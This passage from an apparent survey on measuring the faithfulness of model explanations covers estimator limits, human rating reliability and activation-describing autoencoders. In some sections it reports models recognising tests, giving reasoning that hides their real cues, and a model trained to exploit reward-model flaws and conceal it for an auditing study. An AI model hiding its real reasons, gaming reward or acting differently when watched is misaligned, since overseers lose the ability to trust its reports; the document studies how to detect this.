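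Poole, Ozair and colleagues proved in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) that InfoNCE gives a lower bound on mutual information, and noted that the bound is loose when the true value exceeds log N, where N is the batch size. In that case, a sufficiently powerful network can be expected to settle near log N after a few rounds of training, according to *Skill-aware Mutual Information Optimisation for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). For example, if short rationales shared 10 nats with their inputs and long explanations shared 30, both would score about 4.16 nats with batches of 64. The cap is harmless when the true value is only a few bits, as *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) points out for a problem in physics.

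Larger batches raise the cap slowly. Measuring 10 nats takes a batch of about 22,000 pairs, which requires 485 million comparisons because the network compares every input with every explanation. Measuring 20 nats would take 485 million *pairs*. Poole and colleagues note that the network can learn from smaller batches, but the final measurement still needs a large one. They also propose a compromise with an adjustable setting, α, that raises the cap to log(N/α). With 64 pairs and α = 0.01, the cap would be 8.76 nats, but the estimates would vary more from sample to sample.

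A tester who suspects that InfoNCE has hit its cap can double the batch size. If the estimate rises by about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, it probably reflects the batch size rather than the explanations.

### Would a better estimator help?

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit that does not depend on the estimator. Suppose a method turns N samples into a number B, and that for every possible distribution, B is no higher than the true mutual information with a probability of at least 99%. Then for any distribution and any N of at least 50, with a probability of at least 96%,

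B ≤ 2 ln N + 5 nats.

With 64 samples, the limit is 13.3 nats, which is higher than InfoNCE's cap. But a million samples raise it only to 32.6 nats, and guaranteeing 100 nats would take about 4 × 10²⁰ samples.

The proof uses the fact that a sample from a very large set can look like a sample from an unlimited one. Suppose a bank sends 1,000 denial notices, all worded differently. They could come from an unlimited variety of notices or from a stock of about 70 million, since 1,000 random draws from a stock that large would probably contain no repeats. The stock's entropy is at most about 18 nats, and mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so a method that is safe for every distribution must give an estimate no higher than that for the stock. The method cannot distinguish the two cases, so it must give a similarly low estimate for the unlimited variety, even if the true value is in the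 hundreds.

The theorem covers only lower bounds that hold with high confidence for every distribution. Someone who knows more about the distribution may be able to prove a higher bound. An estimator without a guarantee can also be accurate. McAllester and Stratos propose one that estimates two entropies, using models trained to predict the data, and subtracts one from the other. The result may be too high or too low, but in their experiments with artificial data it did better than existing lower bounds. V-information is also a difference between two prediction losses, but the theorem does not apply to it because it is not an estimate of mutual information.

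Another option is to use an upper bound, which Poole and colleagues give for cases where the probability of one variable given the other is known. This applies to some self-explanations, because a tester with access to a language model's probabilities can calculate how likely the model was to write a given explanation for a given input. Unlike the matching lower bound, the upper bound is not capped at log N, so the gap between the two widens when there is a lot of information to measure.

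Some estimators avoid InfoNCE's cap and have a different problem. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, studied two of them, MINE and NWJ. Both involve an average that depends heavily on rare, extremely large values, which a sample usually misses. Even when the network has learned the ideal function, the variance of NWJ is at least

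(e^I − 1)/n,

where I is the true mutual information in nats and n is the number of samples in that average. MINE has the same limit for large n. With 64 samples and a true value of 2 nats, the standard deviation is at least 0.32 nats. At 10 nats it is at least 18.6, almost twice the quantity being measured.

Song and Ermon also tested whether estimators obey basic rules of mutual information. None of the estimators they examined passed every test on images. One rule is that two independent copies of a pair of variables have twice the mutual information of one copy. Estimators that learn to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones broke this rule when the true mutual information was high. A tester can apply the same check to explanations by joining two unrelated inputs, joining their explanations, and seeing whether the estimate roughly doubles.

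More recent estimators have not solved the problem. In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (July 2026), Foresti, Franzese and colleagues compared older and newer methods on data with known mutual information. The estimates levelled off at high true values for every estimator and every distribution, especially when the data had few dimensions. Too few samples are one cause, and rounding is another, even in the simplest cases. Two normally distributed numbers with a correlation of 0.999999 share 6.56 nats, while perfectly correlated ones share an infinite amount. The difference between those correlations is about the smallest that standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent.

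One estimator in the benchmark, which learns to model the data, recovered about 100 of 128 nats spread across 64 dimensions. This does not contradict the theorem, because the estimator offers no guarantee. When Foresti and colleagues switched the data from normally to uniformly distributed numbers, keeping the true information the same, the estimator recovered only 50 nats. Nobody knows the true value for real explanations, so a tester could easily mistake a similar change in score for a difference in quality.

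### How much can masking reveal?

Estimating a score is not the only step that can run out of information. Attribution methods such as LIME and KernelSHAP hide random parts of an input, query the model on each altered version, and work out which parts mattered. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, treat this as sending a message over a noisy line. The message is the set of features that matter, and each query delivers part of it. If a query supplies at most C bits, T queries supply at most T × C. Finding which k of d features matter, when every set is equally likely, takes

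log₂ (d choose k) bits.

Picking the right ten words out of a 400-word review takes 64.5 bits of information. If the tester sees only the model's yes-or-no verdict, each query supplies at most 1 bit, so finding the words takes at least 65 queries. If 90% of the altered reviews get the same verdict, each query supplies at most 0.469 bits, and the minimum rises to 138 queries. Picking the right two of the review's 20 sentences takes only 7.6 bits.

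Karakaya and Ercetin prove that if a task needs more bits per query than the limit C, the probability of identifying the wrong set approaches 1 as the task and the number of queries grow together. This holds for any method, including one that chooses each query based on earlier answers. Below the limit, under a simple additive model with random noise, the probability that an exhaustive search finds the right set approaches 1.

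Practical methods need more queries than the theoretical minimum. In a simulation with 12 features, two of which mattered, an exhaustive search through all 66 pairs began to succeed close to that minimum. A regression like LIME's needed more queries, and one like KernelSHAP's needed more still. An unstable attribution may mean that the tester made too few queries for any method, or just for the one in use.

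Asking for finer detail has the same effect as making fewer queries. Karakaya and Ercetin divided a photograph of an astronaut into regions and built an artificial model that responded only to the face. With 300 queries, the attributions matched the face well when there were far fewer than 150 regions, but they got worse with more regions and were nearly useless at around 300. This test alone does not show that the queries supplied too little information, because the regression it used performs poorly whenever there are about as many unknowns as queries. In another test, Karakaya and Ercetin estimated the information directly, and the attributions from a LIME-style method got sharply worse once the task needed more information than the queries supplied.

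The limit is less certain for real models. Most are not additive, and Karakaya and Ercetin treat the effects of interactions between features as random noise. They describe the resulting value of C as a lower bound, but showing that an explanation is impossible requires an upper bound, so some explanations beyond the calculated limit may be recoverable. The theorem also concerns finding exactly the right set, so an attribution that finds nine of the ten important words counts as a failure, though it could still be useful.

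### When models stop failing the test

Tests that count visible failures have the opposite problem, because their scores approach zero. Planted hints reveal something only if they mislead the model, and paired questions only if the model contradicts itself. Both happen less often as models improve, which Mayne and colleagues call the vanishing signal problem.

Anthropic has run into this ceiling. In its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025), it wrote that its best earlier tests relied on subtle misbehaviour that it no longer regularly saw in recent models, so the results were "not meaningful". Anthropic instead read the model's reasoning, including a large sample from late in training. It found no cases that were clearly misleading about what the model did next, so it expected the reasoning to be reasonably faithful. But this kind of review can only catch reasoning that conflicts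 with something else in the transcript. If an applicant's religion changes a loan decision and the model cites debt instead, nothing in a single transcript looks suspicious.

In *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, hints still changed more than 10,000 answers. A judge model rated 69.7% of the explanations for those answers as faithful, with rates ranging from 35.5% for one type of social pressure to 79.4% for hints that involved unethical conduct. The average therefore depends on which hints still change answers. If the models had ignored both types of social pressure, the average would have risen to about 77% without any improvement in the explanations.

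Suppose three models each answer 1,000 questions with planted hints:

| Model | Hints followed | Followed but not mentioned | Share of all questions | Share of followed hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 300 | 180 | 18% | 60% |
| Newer model that ignores most hints | 5 | 3 | 0.3% | 60% |
| Newer model that reports hints | 300 | 3 | 0.3% | 1% |

Both newer models have a failure rate of 0.3% across all questions, but only the one that reports hints has become more faithful. The other resists hints better, but its explanations are no more faithful than before. The standard test described in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* separates the two by scoring only the answers that a hint changed. But this leaves only five cases for the model that resists hints. It failed to mention the hint in three of them, which is compatible with a true omission rate anywhere from about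 15% to 95%. Even if it had mentioned all five hints, its true omission rate could be as high as 45%. A near-zero rate therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports how many answers the hints changed.

It also helps to run the test on explanations that are known to be unfaithful. *SIFT* (2026) describes one way to create them, by planting a cue that decides the answer but is left out of the reasoning. The models that Anthropic trained to exploit hints without admitting it would serve the same purpose. If the test also gives these explanations a near-zero failure rate, it cannot detect unfaithfulness.

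*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared one metric with human labels and found that it tended to score unfaithful reasoning higher than faithful reasoning. The metric's result was 0.349 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. The metric appears to give higher scores to reasoning the model cannot do without, but a model that has actually solved a problem can often work out the answer again when some steps are missing. Known cases are also still hard to classify, so scores on tests of this kind are far from their ceiling. The best detector in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) had a balanced accuracy of about 0.75, where guessing gives 0.5.

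Simulatability can still be measured when hints no longer work. It does not depend on failures, since any competent model should change its answer when relevant facts change. Explanations from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model for which Anthropic had no meaningful test, removed only about a third of predictors' errors. Even allowing for randomness and weak predictors, one would expect a larger reduction if the lack of visible failures meant that its explanations were nearly complete.

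Simulatability could also become uninformative if predictors can foresee a strong model's answers just by answering correctly themselves. Mayne and colleagues partly avoid this by using questions with uncertain answers, such as whether an employee will soon leave.

A low failure rate might also mean that the model recognised the test. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much more likely than its predecessors to consider whether it was being tested, which made its behaviour in realistic settings harder to predict. Mayne and colleagues saw occasional signs of this too, and they tested only situations where models had no clear reason to misreport their reasoning. A low failure rate would therefore be more convincing on realistic loan files than on quiz questions with planted hints.

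## What do human ratings measure, and how far do raters agree?

Many studies ask people to assess explanations, either in place of an automatic score or as a check on one. Some have people mark the words that justify an answer, then measure how much a model's rationale overlaps with those words. Others ask people to rate an explanation, for instance from 1 (not at all convincing) to 5 (very convincing). Both approaches measure plausibility more directly than faithfulness. In the loan case, most people would mark the applicant's low income and rate the bank's notice highly, although the model's decision depended on age.

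### Overlap with the words that people mark

The usual measures of overlap are token F1 and intersection over union (IoU). If M is the set of words in the model's rationale and H is the set that people marked, then

precision = |M ∩ H| / |M|, recall = |M ∩ H| / |H|

token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

IoU = |M ∩ H| / |M ∪ H|

Precision is the share of the words the model cites that people also marked, and recall is the share of the words people marked that the model also cites. In the earlier ten-word film review, "This two-hour film has superb acting, and I laughed throughout", a person might mark "superb acting" and "I laughed throughout", five words in total.

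| Model's rationale | Token F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| "superb acting" | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| "film" and "superb acting" | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Every word | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Adding the irrelevant word "film" lowers both scores, as it should, but citing the whole review gives the highest score. For a single explanation, the two measures always rank rationales in the same order, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). Benchmarks often count a rationale as a match only if its IoU reaches 50%. In the example, only the whole-review rationale would pass.

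Greater overlap with the evidence people mark sometimes goes with greater faithfulness. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models classify film reviews and pairs of sentences, then edit each text to reverse their own answers. Faithfulness was the share of edits that reversed the model's answer, and overlap was the share of changes that fell on words people had marked as evidence. Larger models did better on both measures, with model size correlating at 0.87 with faithfulness and 0.78 with overlap.

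But when the researchers changed the prompt instead of the model, the two measures moved in opposite directions. Asking a model to identify the key words behind its answer before editing them increased the overlap but made the edits less likely to reverse the answer. Kalyvas and colleagues think this prompt leads a model to pick words that look like evidence, whether or not they affect its decision. Overlap would therefore have been a fair guide to choosing a model, but it would have misled someone choosing a prompt.

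*Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) found that rationales chosen by language models matched human highlights more closely than rationales from a feature attribution method did, but that the two were about equally faithful. *Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) also found that self-explanations largely correlate with human judgement but do not fully follow the model's decision process. It suggests that a model asked to pick out the important words guesses based on its training data. A model trained on a lot of human writing may be able to predict which words people would choose, even if it cannot report which ones it used.

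Developers can also train a model to match human highlights. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, compared ways of doing this for hate-speech classifiers. On English posts, aligning the model's attention weights with the highlights gave a token F1 of 0.651 for overlap with them, while first training the model to fill in missing highlights gave 0.504. The first model did better on sufficiency (−0.013 against 0.067, where lower is better) but worse on comprehensiveness (0.417 against 0.479, where higher is better). Its greater plausibility therefore did not show which model's rationales were more faithful.

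### Can people judge faithfulness?

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgements of an explanation's quality. People who cannot see the model's computation can only compare the explanation with their own idea of a sensible reason, which is most dangerous when they don't realise they are doing it. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may base a legal decision on reasoning that the model never used.

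*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) supports the argument with a thought experiment. If someone kept a faithful explanation but replaced the model with one that gave the same answer for different reasons, the explanation would become unfaithful, but readers would have no reason to change their ratings.

Researchers still sometimes ask people to rate faithfulness. Muscato and colleagues had five people rate the highlighted words for 40 posts. One question was whether the highlights showed what had probably influenced the model, and whether removing them would probably change its prediction. The raters saw only the post, the prediction and the highlights, so they had to guess. For one post, four of them gave the highest score of 5 and the other gave 3. For another, three gave 4, one gave 3 and one gave 2. Even unanimous ratings would have shown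 only that the raters expected the same result. To find out whether the prediction changes, researchers have to remove the words and run the model again.

The argument is weaker when people see more than one decision. If they also see that the bank's model approves the same file with the age changed to 40, they can tell that "low income" does not explain the difference. They can also reject an explanation that cites something missing from the file. People can therefore recognise some unfaithful explanations by comparing them with the facts of the case and the model's behaviour, but not by judging how convincing they sound.

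Ratings are still worth using when the aim is to produce explanations that people can use. Schuff and colleagues assume faithfulness and ask what else makes an explanation good. They see an explanation as something one party gives to another, so its quality depends on who receives it and why. A heat map of word importance may suit a developer but confuse a customer, and a perfect explanation in Spanish is useless to someone who reads only English. Removal tests would not detect these problems. If applicants cannot understand a faithful denial notice, the bank needs to ask them what is wrong with it.

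Researchers have also used ratings to study models' internal states. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 paper from Google DeepMind, compared two methods for extracting features, meaning patterns of activity inside a model. Raters looked at texts that activated each feature and judged whether it had a clear meaning, without knowing which method had found it. The two methods did about equally well. Blinding kept the raters from favouring the new method, but their impressions were still not evidence of what a feature does in the model. Researchers now do much of this work with automatic interpretability scores.

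### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two people judge whether each of 100 explanations is good or bad.

| | Rater B: good | Rater B: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: good | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Rater A: bad | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 of the 100, which sounds high. But each of them says "good" 80% of the time, so they would often agree even if they answered at random. Both would say "good" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and "bad" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, for an expected agreement of 68%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o as the observed agreement and p_e as the agreement expected by chance,

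κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each rater had called half the explanations good, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. The lower figure reflects a real weakness in the ratings. Of the 30 explanations that at least one rater called bad, both raters called only 10 bad.

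Kappa also doesn't reward rationales for citing everything. A tester can treat the model and the person as two raters who label each word as evidence or not. For the film review, citing "superb acting" then gives a kappa of 0.40, and adding "film" lowers it to 0.20. Citing every word gives 0, although it had the highest F1. Brandl and Eberle use kappa rather than F1 to compare self-explanations with human rationales.

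Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters and allows for missing ratings. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so, as with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the English dataset that Muscato and colleagues used, three people classified each post as normal, offensive or hate speech and marked the words that supported their choice. Alpha was 0.42 for the classifications and 0.49 for the marked words. In a Portuguese dataset, two experts decided only whether each comment was offensive, and alpha was 0.75 for the classifications and 0.62 for the words.

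Agreement between people provides a baseline for interpreting a model's overlap score. For the English posts, the average IoU between two people's highlights was only 0.35. A model whose rationales had an IoU of 0.35 with one person's highlights would therefore match that person about as well as another person does.

### Averaging ratings, and the limit on correlations

For ratings on a scale, researchers often report an intraclass correlation. The single-rater version estimates what fraction of the variance in ratings comes from differences between the explanations. If it is 0.10, a tenth of the variance comes from those differences, and the rest comes from how strict the raters are, their individual tastes, and chance.

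Averaging over several people cancels out much of the rest. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of an average over k raters is

r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With r = 0.10 and k = 24, this is 2.4 / 3.3, or about 0.73. The average rating can therefore be fairly reliable even when individual raters are not, although reaching 0.90 would take 81 raters.

Averaging ratings cannot remove a mistake that the raters share. If nearly everyone finds "low income" a more convincing reason for denial than "age 67", a larger panel will only measure that preference more precisely.

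Reliability also limits how well any automatic metric can correlate with ratings. Random errors in either one weaken the correlation between them, and its expected value cannot exceed

√(reliability of the metric × reliability of the ratings).

In the example, a metric that perfectly captured what raters have in common would correlate at only √0.10 = 0.32 with one rater's scores, but at √0.73 = 0.85 with the average of 24 raters. A correlation of 0.3 would be close to the best possible result with one rater but a weak result with the average. Studies that compare a metric with human ratings therefore need to report how reliable the ratings are.

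### Five scales that behaved as one

For *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) collected 2,004 sets of ratings of counterfactual explanations from 167 people recruited online. These explanations described how a case would have to change for a model to classify it differently. One model classified mushrooms as edible or inedible, another estimated obesity levels and a third predicted heart disease. Each participant rated 12 of the 85 explanations, so each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings.

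Participants used a four-point scale to judge whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, sufficiently detailed and satisfying. Agreement between individuals was low. The average ratings were more reliable, but the researchers still describe their reliability as modest.

Participants' answers to the five questions were closely related. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the items on a questionnaire vary together, was 0.88, and a single underlying dimension accounted for 74.1% of the variance. Liedeker and colleagues therefore averaged the five answers into one quality score. Reporting them separately might have given the impression of five findings about an explanation when participants had mostly recorded one general impression of it.

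The first question was about the prediction, so participants who thought the model was right apparently also tended to like its explanation. This is a problem for using ratings as evidence of faithfulness, because a model can be right for reasons the explanation doesn't mention.

The researchers then compared the ratings with seven automatic metrics. These included the number of features that the explanation changed, the distance between the original and changed cases, and whether the changes involved the features with the highest Shapley values. Across all 85 explanations, only one metric had a statistically significant correlation with the quality score, at 0.307. That metric measured whether the changed case was closer to examples of its new class than to those of any other class. The correlations for the other six were between −0.1 and 0.1.

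Unreliable ratings cannot fully explain such low correlations. If the averages had a reliability of 0.5, a measured correlation of 0.1 would correspond to only about 0.14 with perfectly reliable ratings. More importantly, the results differed between datasets. One metric, which measures how unrelated the changed features are, correlated negatively with several ratings for mushrooms and positively for obesity. Liedeker and colleagues infer that people wanted smaller changes for mushrooms and richer explanations for obesity. This inference is right only if they reversed the questionnaire's scale before calculating the correlations, because 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no".

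Combining the metrics did not help much to predict the ratings. The researchers tried all 127 possible combinations with several kinds of predictive model, and on average each kind did worse than guessing the mean rating. But with only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only large correlations, of about 0.5 or more, within a dataset.

The study is evidence that the metrics are poor substitutes for asking people which explanations they like. It does not show that the metrics fail to measure faithfulness. Most of the metrics measure how large or realistic a change is, and every explanation in the study was accurate in the sense that the change it described did reverse the model's decision.

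Schuff and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about systems that answer questions and cite supporting sentences from Wikipedia. A public leaderboard ranks these systems by how closely their answers and citations match the ones people chose. The researchers had 75 crowdworkers rate ten real systems and five artificial ones, some of which cited random sentences. Most correlations between the leaderboard's scores and the crowdworkers' ratings were below 0.5.

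The correlation between the main leaderboard score and the ratings also fell over time, from moderate for earlier systems to low or negative for later ones. Schuff and colleagues interpret this as an example of Goodhart's law, because developers had been trying to raise the score. They may be right, but the analysis used overlapping 12-month periods and only ten real systems, so a few unusual systems could have produced the trend.

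### Do people learn more from explanations they rate highly?

People may prefer one explanation but learn more from another. Schuff and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2020) in which participants rated one of two decision aids as more helpful and trustworthy but performed significantly better with the other.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether ratings predict how well an explanation helps someone anticipate a model's behaviour. They trained 32 students to use one of five explanation methods, with film reviews or records of people's incomes. In one test, students predicted a model's outputs for edited cases, first without explanations and then with them. The edits changed the output half the time. Students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the model gave its output.

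Higher ratings did not clearly go with better predictions. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval). For the income records, the range was −2.6 to 5.3 points. Hase and Bansal point out that this doesn't rule out an association. A gain of 5 points per step would add up to about 30 points between the lowest and highest ratings, which would make ratings quite useful. The study also compared each rating with the same person's prediction, and individual ratings are usually noisy, which would hide part of any real association.

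A method's average rating did not consistently match how much it improved people's predictions. An explanation that combined four methods was among the best rated for both kinds of data, but it raised people's accuracy by only 3.8 points for reviews and 0.3 for income records, too little to distinguish from chance. LIME, however, had both the highest average rating and the largest improvement on the income records, at 11.25 points. Ratings may therefore contain some information about usefulness, but the experiment gives no reason to rely on them when a tester could measure people's predictions instead.

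Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 participants, recruited in university classes, written reasoning by OpenAI's GPT-5 in six formats. The problems involved arithmetic, logic or facts from several documents. GPT-5 had solved each one correctly in every format, and the researchers had planted a single error in some of the reasoning. Participants had to say whether there was an error and, if so, in which step. At the end, they chose the format they preferred.

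| Format | Preferred by | False alarms on correct reasoning | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Step by step | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common answer of five attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

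Lim and colleagues conclude that participants' preferences and performance diverge sharply. The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, had more than twice as many false alarms as plain step-by-step reasoning, and participants located far fewer of its errors. Participants most often said that the series of smaller problems made errors easiest to locate, but that format had the highest rate of false alarms.

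The evidence for this is uneven. Each participant judged each format only once in this task, so the false-alarm rates represent about 2 out of 26 for step-by-step reasoning and 5 out of 24 for the series of smaller problems, a difference that chance could easily produce. Participants were also partly right about the smaller problems, since they located 90.5% of the errors in that format, the second-best result. The gap between 95.5% and 57.1% is harder to attribute to chance and is the better reason to distrust the popularity of plans. But the formats differed in length, wording and detail, so the plan itself may not have caused the difficulty.

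None of these tasks measures faithfulness. Participants looked for mistakes by comparing the reasoning with the problem. They could do this without knowing whether GPT-5 used that reasoning to reach its answer.

### Noise, expertise and ambiguity

Low agreement can mean that raters were careless, that they knew different things, or that the case was open to more than one reasonable reading. An agreement statistic does not distinguish between these causes. One way to separate them is to have the same people rate the same explanations again after a few weeks. If they contradict their own earlier ratings, much of the disagreement is probably noise, and clearer instructions, attention checks or more raters should help. If each person repeats their earlier ratings, the differences between raters are stable and need an explanation.

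Some disagreement in the hate-speech data seems to come from different interpretations. Three people classified a post that insulted supporters of illegal immigration and refugees. Two called it hate speech. The third called it merely offensive and was the only one to mark the word "idiot", which makes sense if they saw the post mainly as a personal insult. A majority vote would label the post as hate speech and drop "idiot" from the rationale, so a model that cited the word would lose points even though one rater had a reasonable basis for marking it.

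Muscato and colleagues suggest keeping such differences by weighting each word by the share of people who marked it. In the example, "immigration" would have a weight of 1 and "idiot" a weight of one third. This preserves minority views but also mistakes, because a word that one person marked by accident gets the same weight as a word that one person marked for a good reason.

The effect of expertise on agreement is harder to isolate. The experts who labelled the Portuguese comments agreed more than the people who labelled the English posts, but their task was also easier because they had two categories instead of three. Liedeker and colleagues did not test what their participants knew about mushrooms or heart disease, so they could not tell whether informed raters agreed more than uninformed ones.

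When groups of raters differ, an overall average can hide what each group needs. Suppose a bank tests a technical and a plain version of a denial notice. Loan officers rate the technical version 5 and the plain version 3, and applicants do the reverse. With equal numbers of each, both versions average 4, and the bank might conclude that the wording makes no difference. Recruiting more raters in the same proportions would make the average more precise but wouldn't correct that conclusion. Separate averages for each group would show that the bank should send applicants the plain version.

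Separate averages make sense here because each group is the best judge of which notice it finds clear. They would not help if loan officers thought the model had relied on income and applicants thought it had relied on age. What the model relied on doesn't depend on which group is asked, and the bank could try to find out by testing the model.

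## Can descriptions of a model's internal states be checked?

The bank could also look inside the model. When a language model reads a loan file, each layer computes a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or part of a word). Later layers use these numbers to compute the decision. A description such as "the applicant is near retirement age" would be much easier to understand than the numbers. But nobody has a correct description to compare it with, so researchers have to check it indirectly.

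### Rebuilding an activation from its description

One way to check a description is to see whether it contains enough information to rebuild the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) uses this idea in a tool called a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a few short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only this text and tries to produce the original list of numbers.

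Training has two stages. Without preparation, copies of the model wrote nonsense, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read the beginnings of many texts and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" where each one stopped. The verbaliser learned to write these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the guesses. In the second stage, the verbaliser writes its own descriptions, and training rewards those from which the reconstructor best reproduces the original activations. The reconstructor keeps learning from the same descriptions. A penalty for straying too far from the first stage's style helps keep the text readable.

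The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, h̄ is the average activation, and ‖…‖² is the squared distance between two lists of numbers. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. The first stage typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### From variance to bits

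A good reconstruction guarantees that the description carries some information about the activation. Take a single number x from the activation, and assume that it follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with variance σ². If the reconstruction explains 0.70 of that variance, its average squared error is 0.30σ². No distribution with that average squared error has more entropy than a normal one, so this limits how much uncertainty about x can remain once the description is known. The description must therefore provide at least

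½ log₂(σ² / 0.30σ²) = ½ log₂(1/0.30) = 0.87 bits.

This is a minimum, because the reconstructor may not use everything in the text. For a whole activation, the minimum depends on how the variance is spread. If an activation consisted of 100 independent numbers with equal variance, explaining 0.70 of the total would take at least 87 bits. If one of those numbers had 90% of the variance, the minimum would be only about 1.1 bits. Two NLAs with the same FVE can therefore convey very different amounts of information.

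The score can also miss information altogether. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an activation that is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, giving 1 bit of information. But left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the reconstructor's best guess stays the same and the description earns no reward.

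A more serious limitation for faithfulness is that neither FVE nor the number of bits depends on what the sentences mean. The verbaliser could write "the applicant owns a boat" whenever the activation encodes an age over 65. If the reconstructor had learned this convention, it would rebuild the activation as well from that sentence as from a true statement of the age. This is a form of leakage, like the highlights that worked as a code for "cat" and "dog". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general point that a sentence can identify an activation without explaining what it does.

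### Anthropic's evidence for the descriptions

Since reconstruction alone cannot show that a description is true, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions in other ways. They first checked whether a grader could use the text to recover facts that the activation probably encoded, such as a user's occupation. Results improved over training for three Claude models, though some gains were small. On one set of classification questions, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three but the best results on four of the five tests, so FVE may be unreliable for comparing models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model that simply read the input would probably do well on all five tests. The tests therefore show that the descriptions contain information about the input, but not how the model used it.

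The researchers also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was not relying on exact wording. This doesn't rule out a code like the boat example, because a reconstructor that had learned the code could still decode "over 65" from a French sentence about a boat.

Steering experiments provide evidence about whether the content of a description affects the model's output. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned rabbits, and the model ended the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. When they added it at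 high enough strength, "mouse" and "house" replaced "rabbit" as the most common endings, although the method succeeded only about half the time.

In another experiment, a user asked for an odd number while the system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering the model with the difference made odd answers much more common. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so the researchers took the increase as evidence that the description had captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which the model reacts as if the prompt had shown a penalty for even numbers. On that reading, the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or just a tendency towards certain answers.

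Their caution seems right, and steering has a further problem. It uses the difference between two reconstructions, so it shows that the reconstructor has learned which direction corresponds to the edit. But that direction might change the output even if the original description was wrong about what the model was planning.

The descriptions also suggested that Claude sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this in the descriptions for 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, 26% of problems in a popular programming benchmark and less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic tended to lower the rate. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that reflected only artificial wording or benchmark formatting would follow the same pattern.

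### Do the descriptions help an investigator?

In an auditing test, Anthropic gave an AI investigator a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes. Without access to the training data, investigators with an NLA found the underlying motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for those without one. The NLA's training data did not mention the motive. However, the NLA began as a copy of the altered model, so the verbaliser may have used information learned in that model's training as well as information in the activation.

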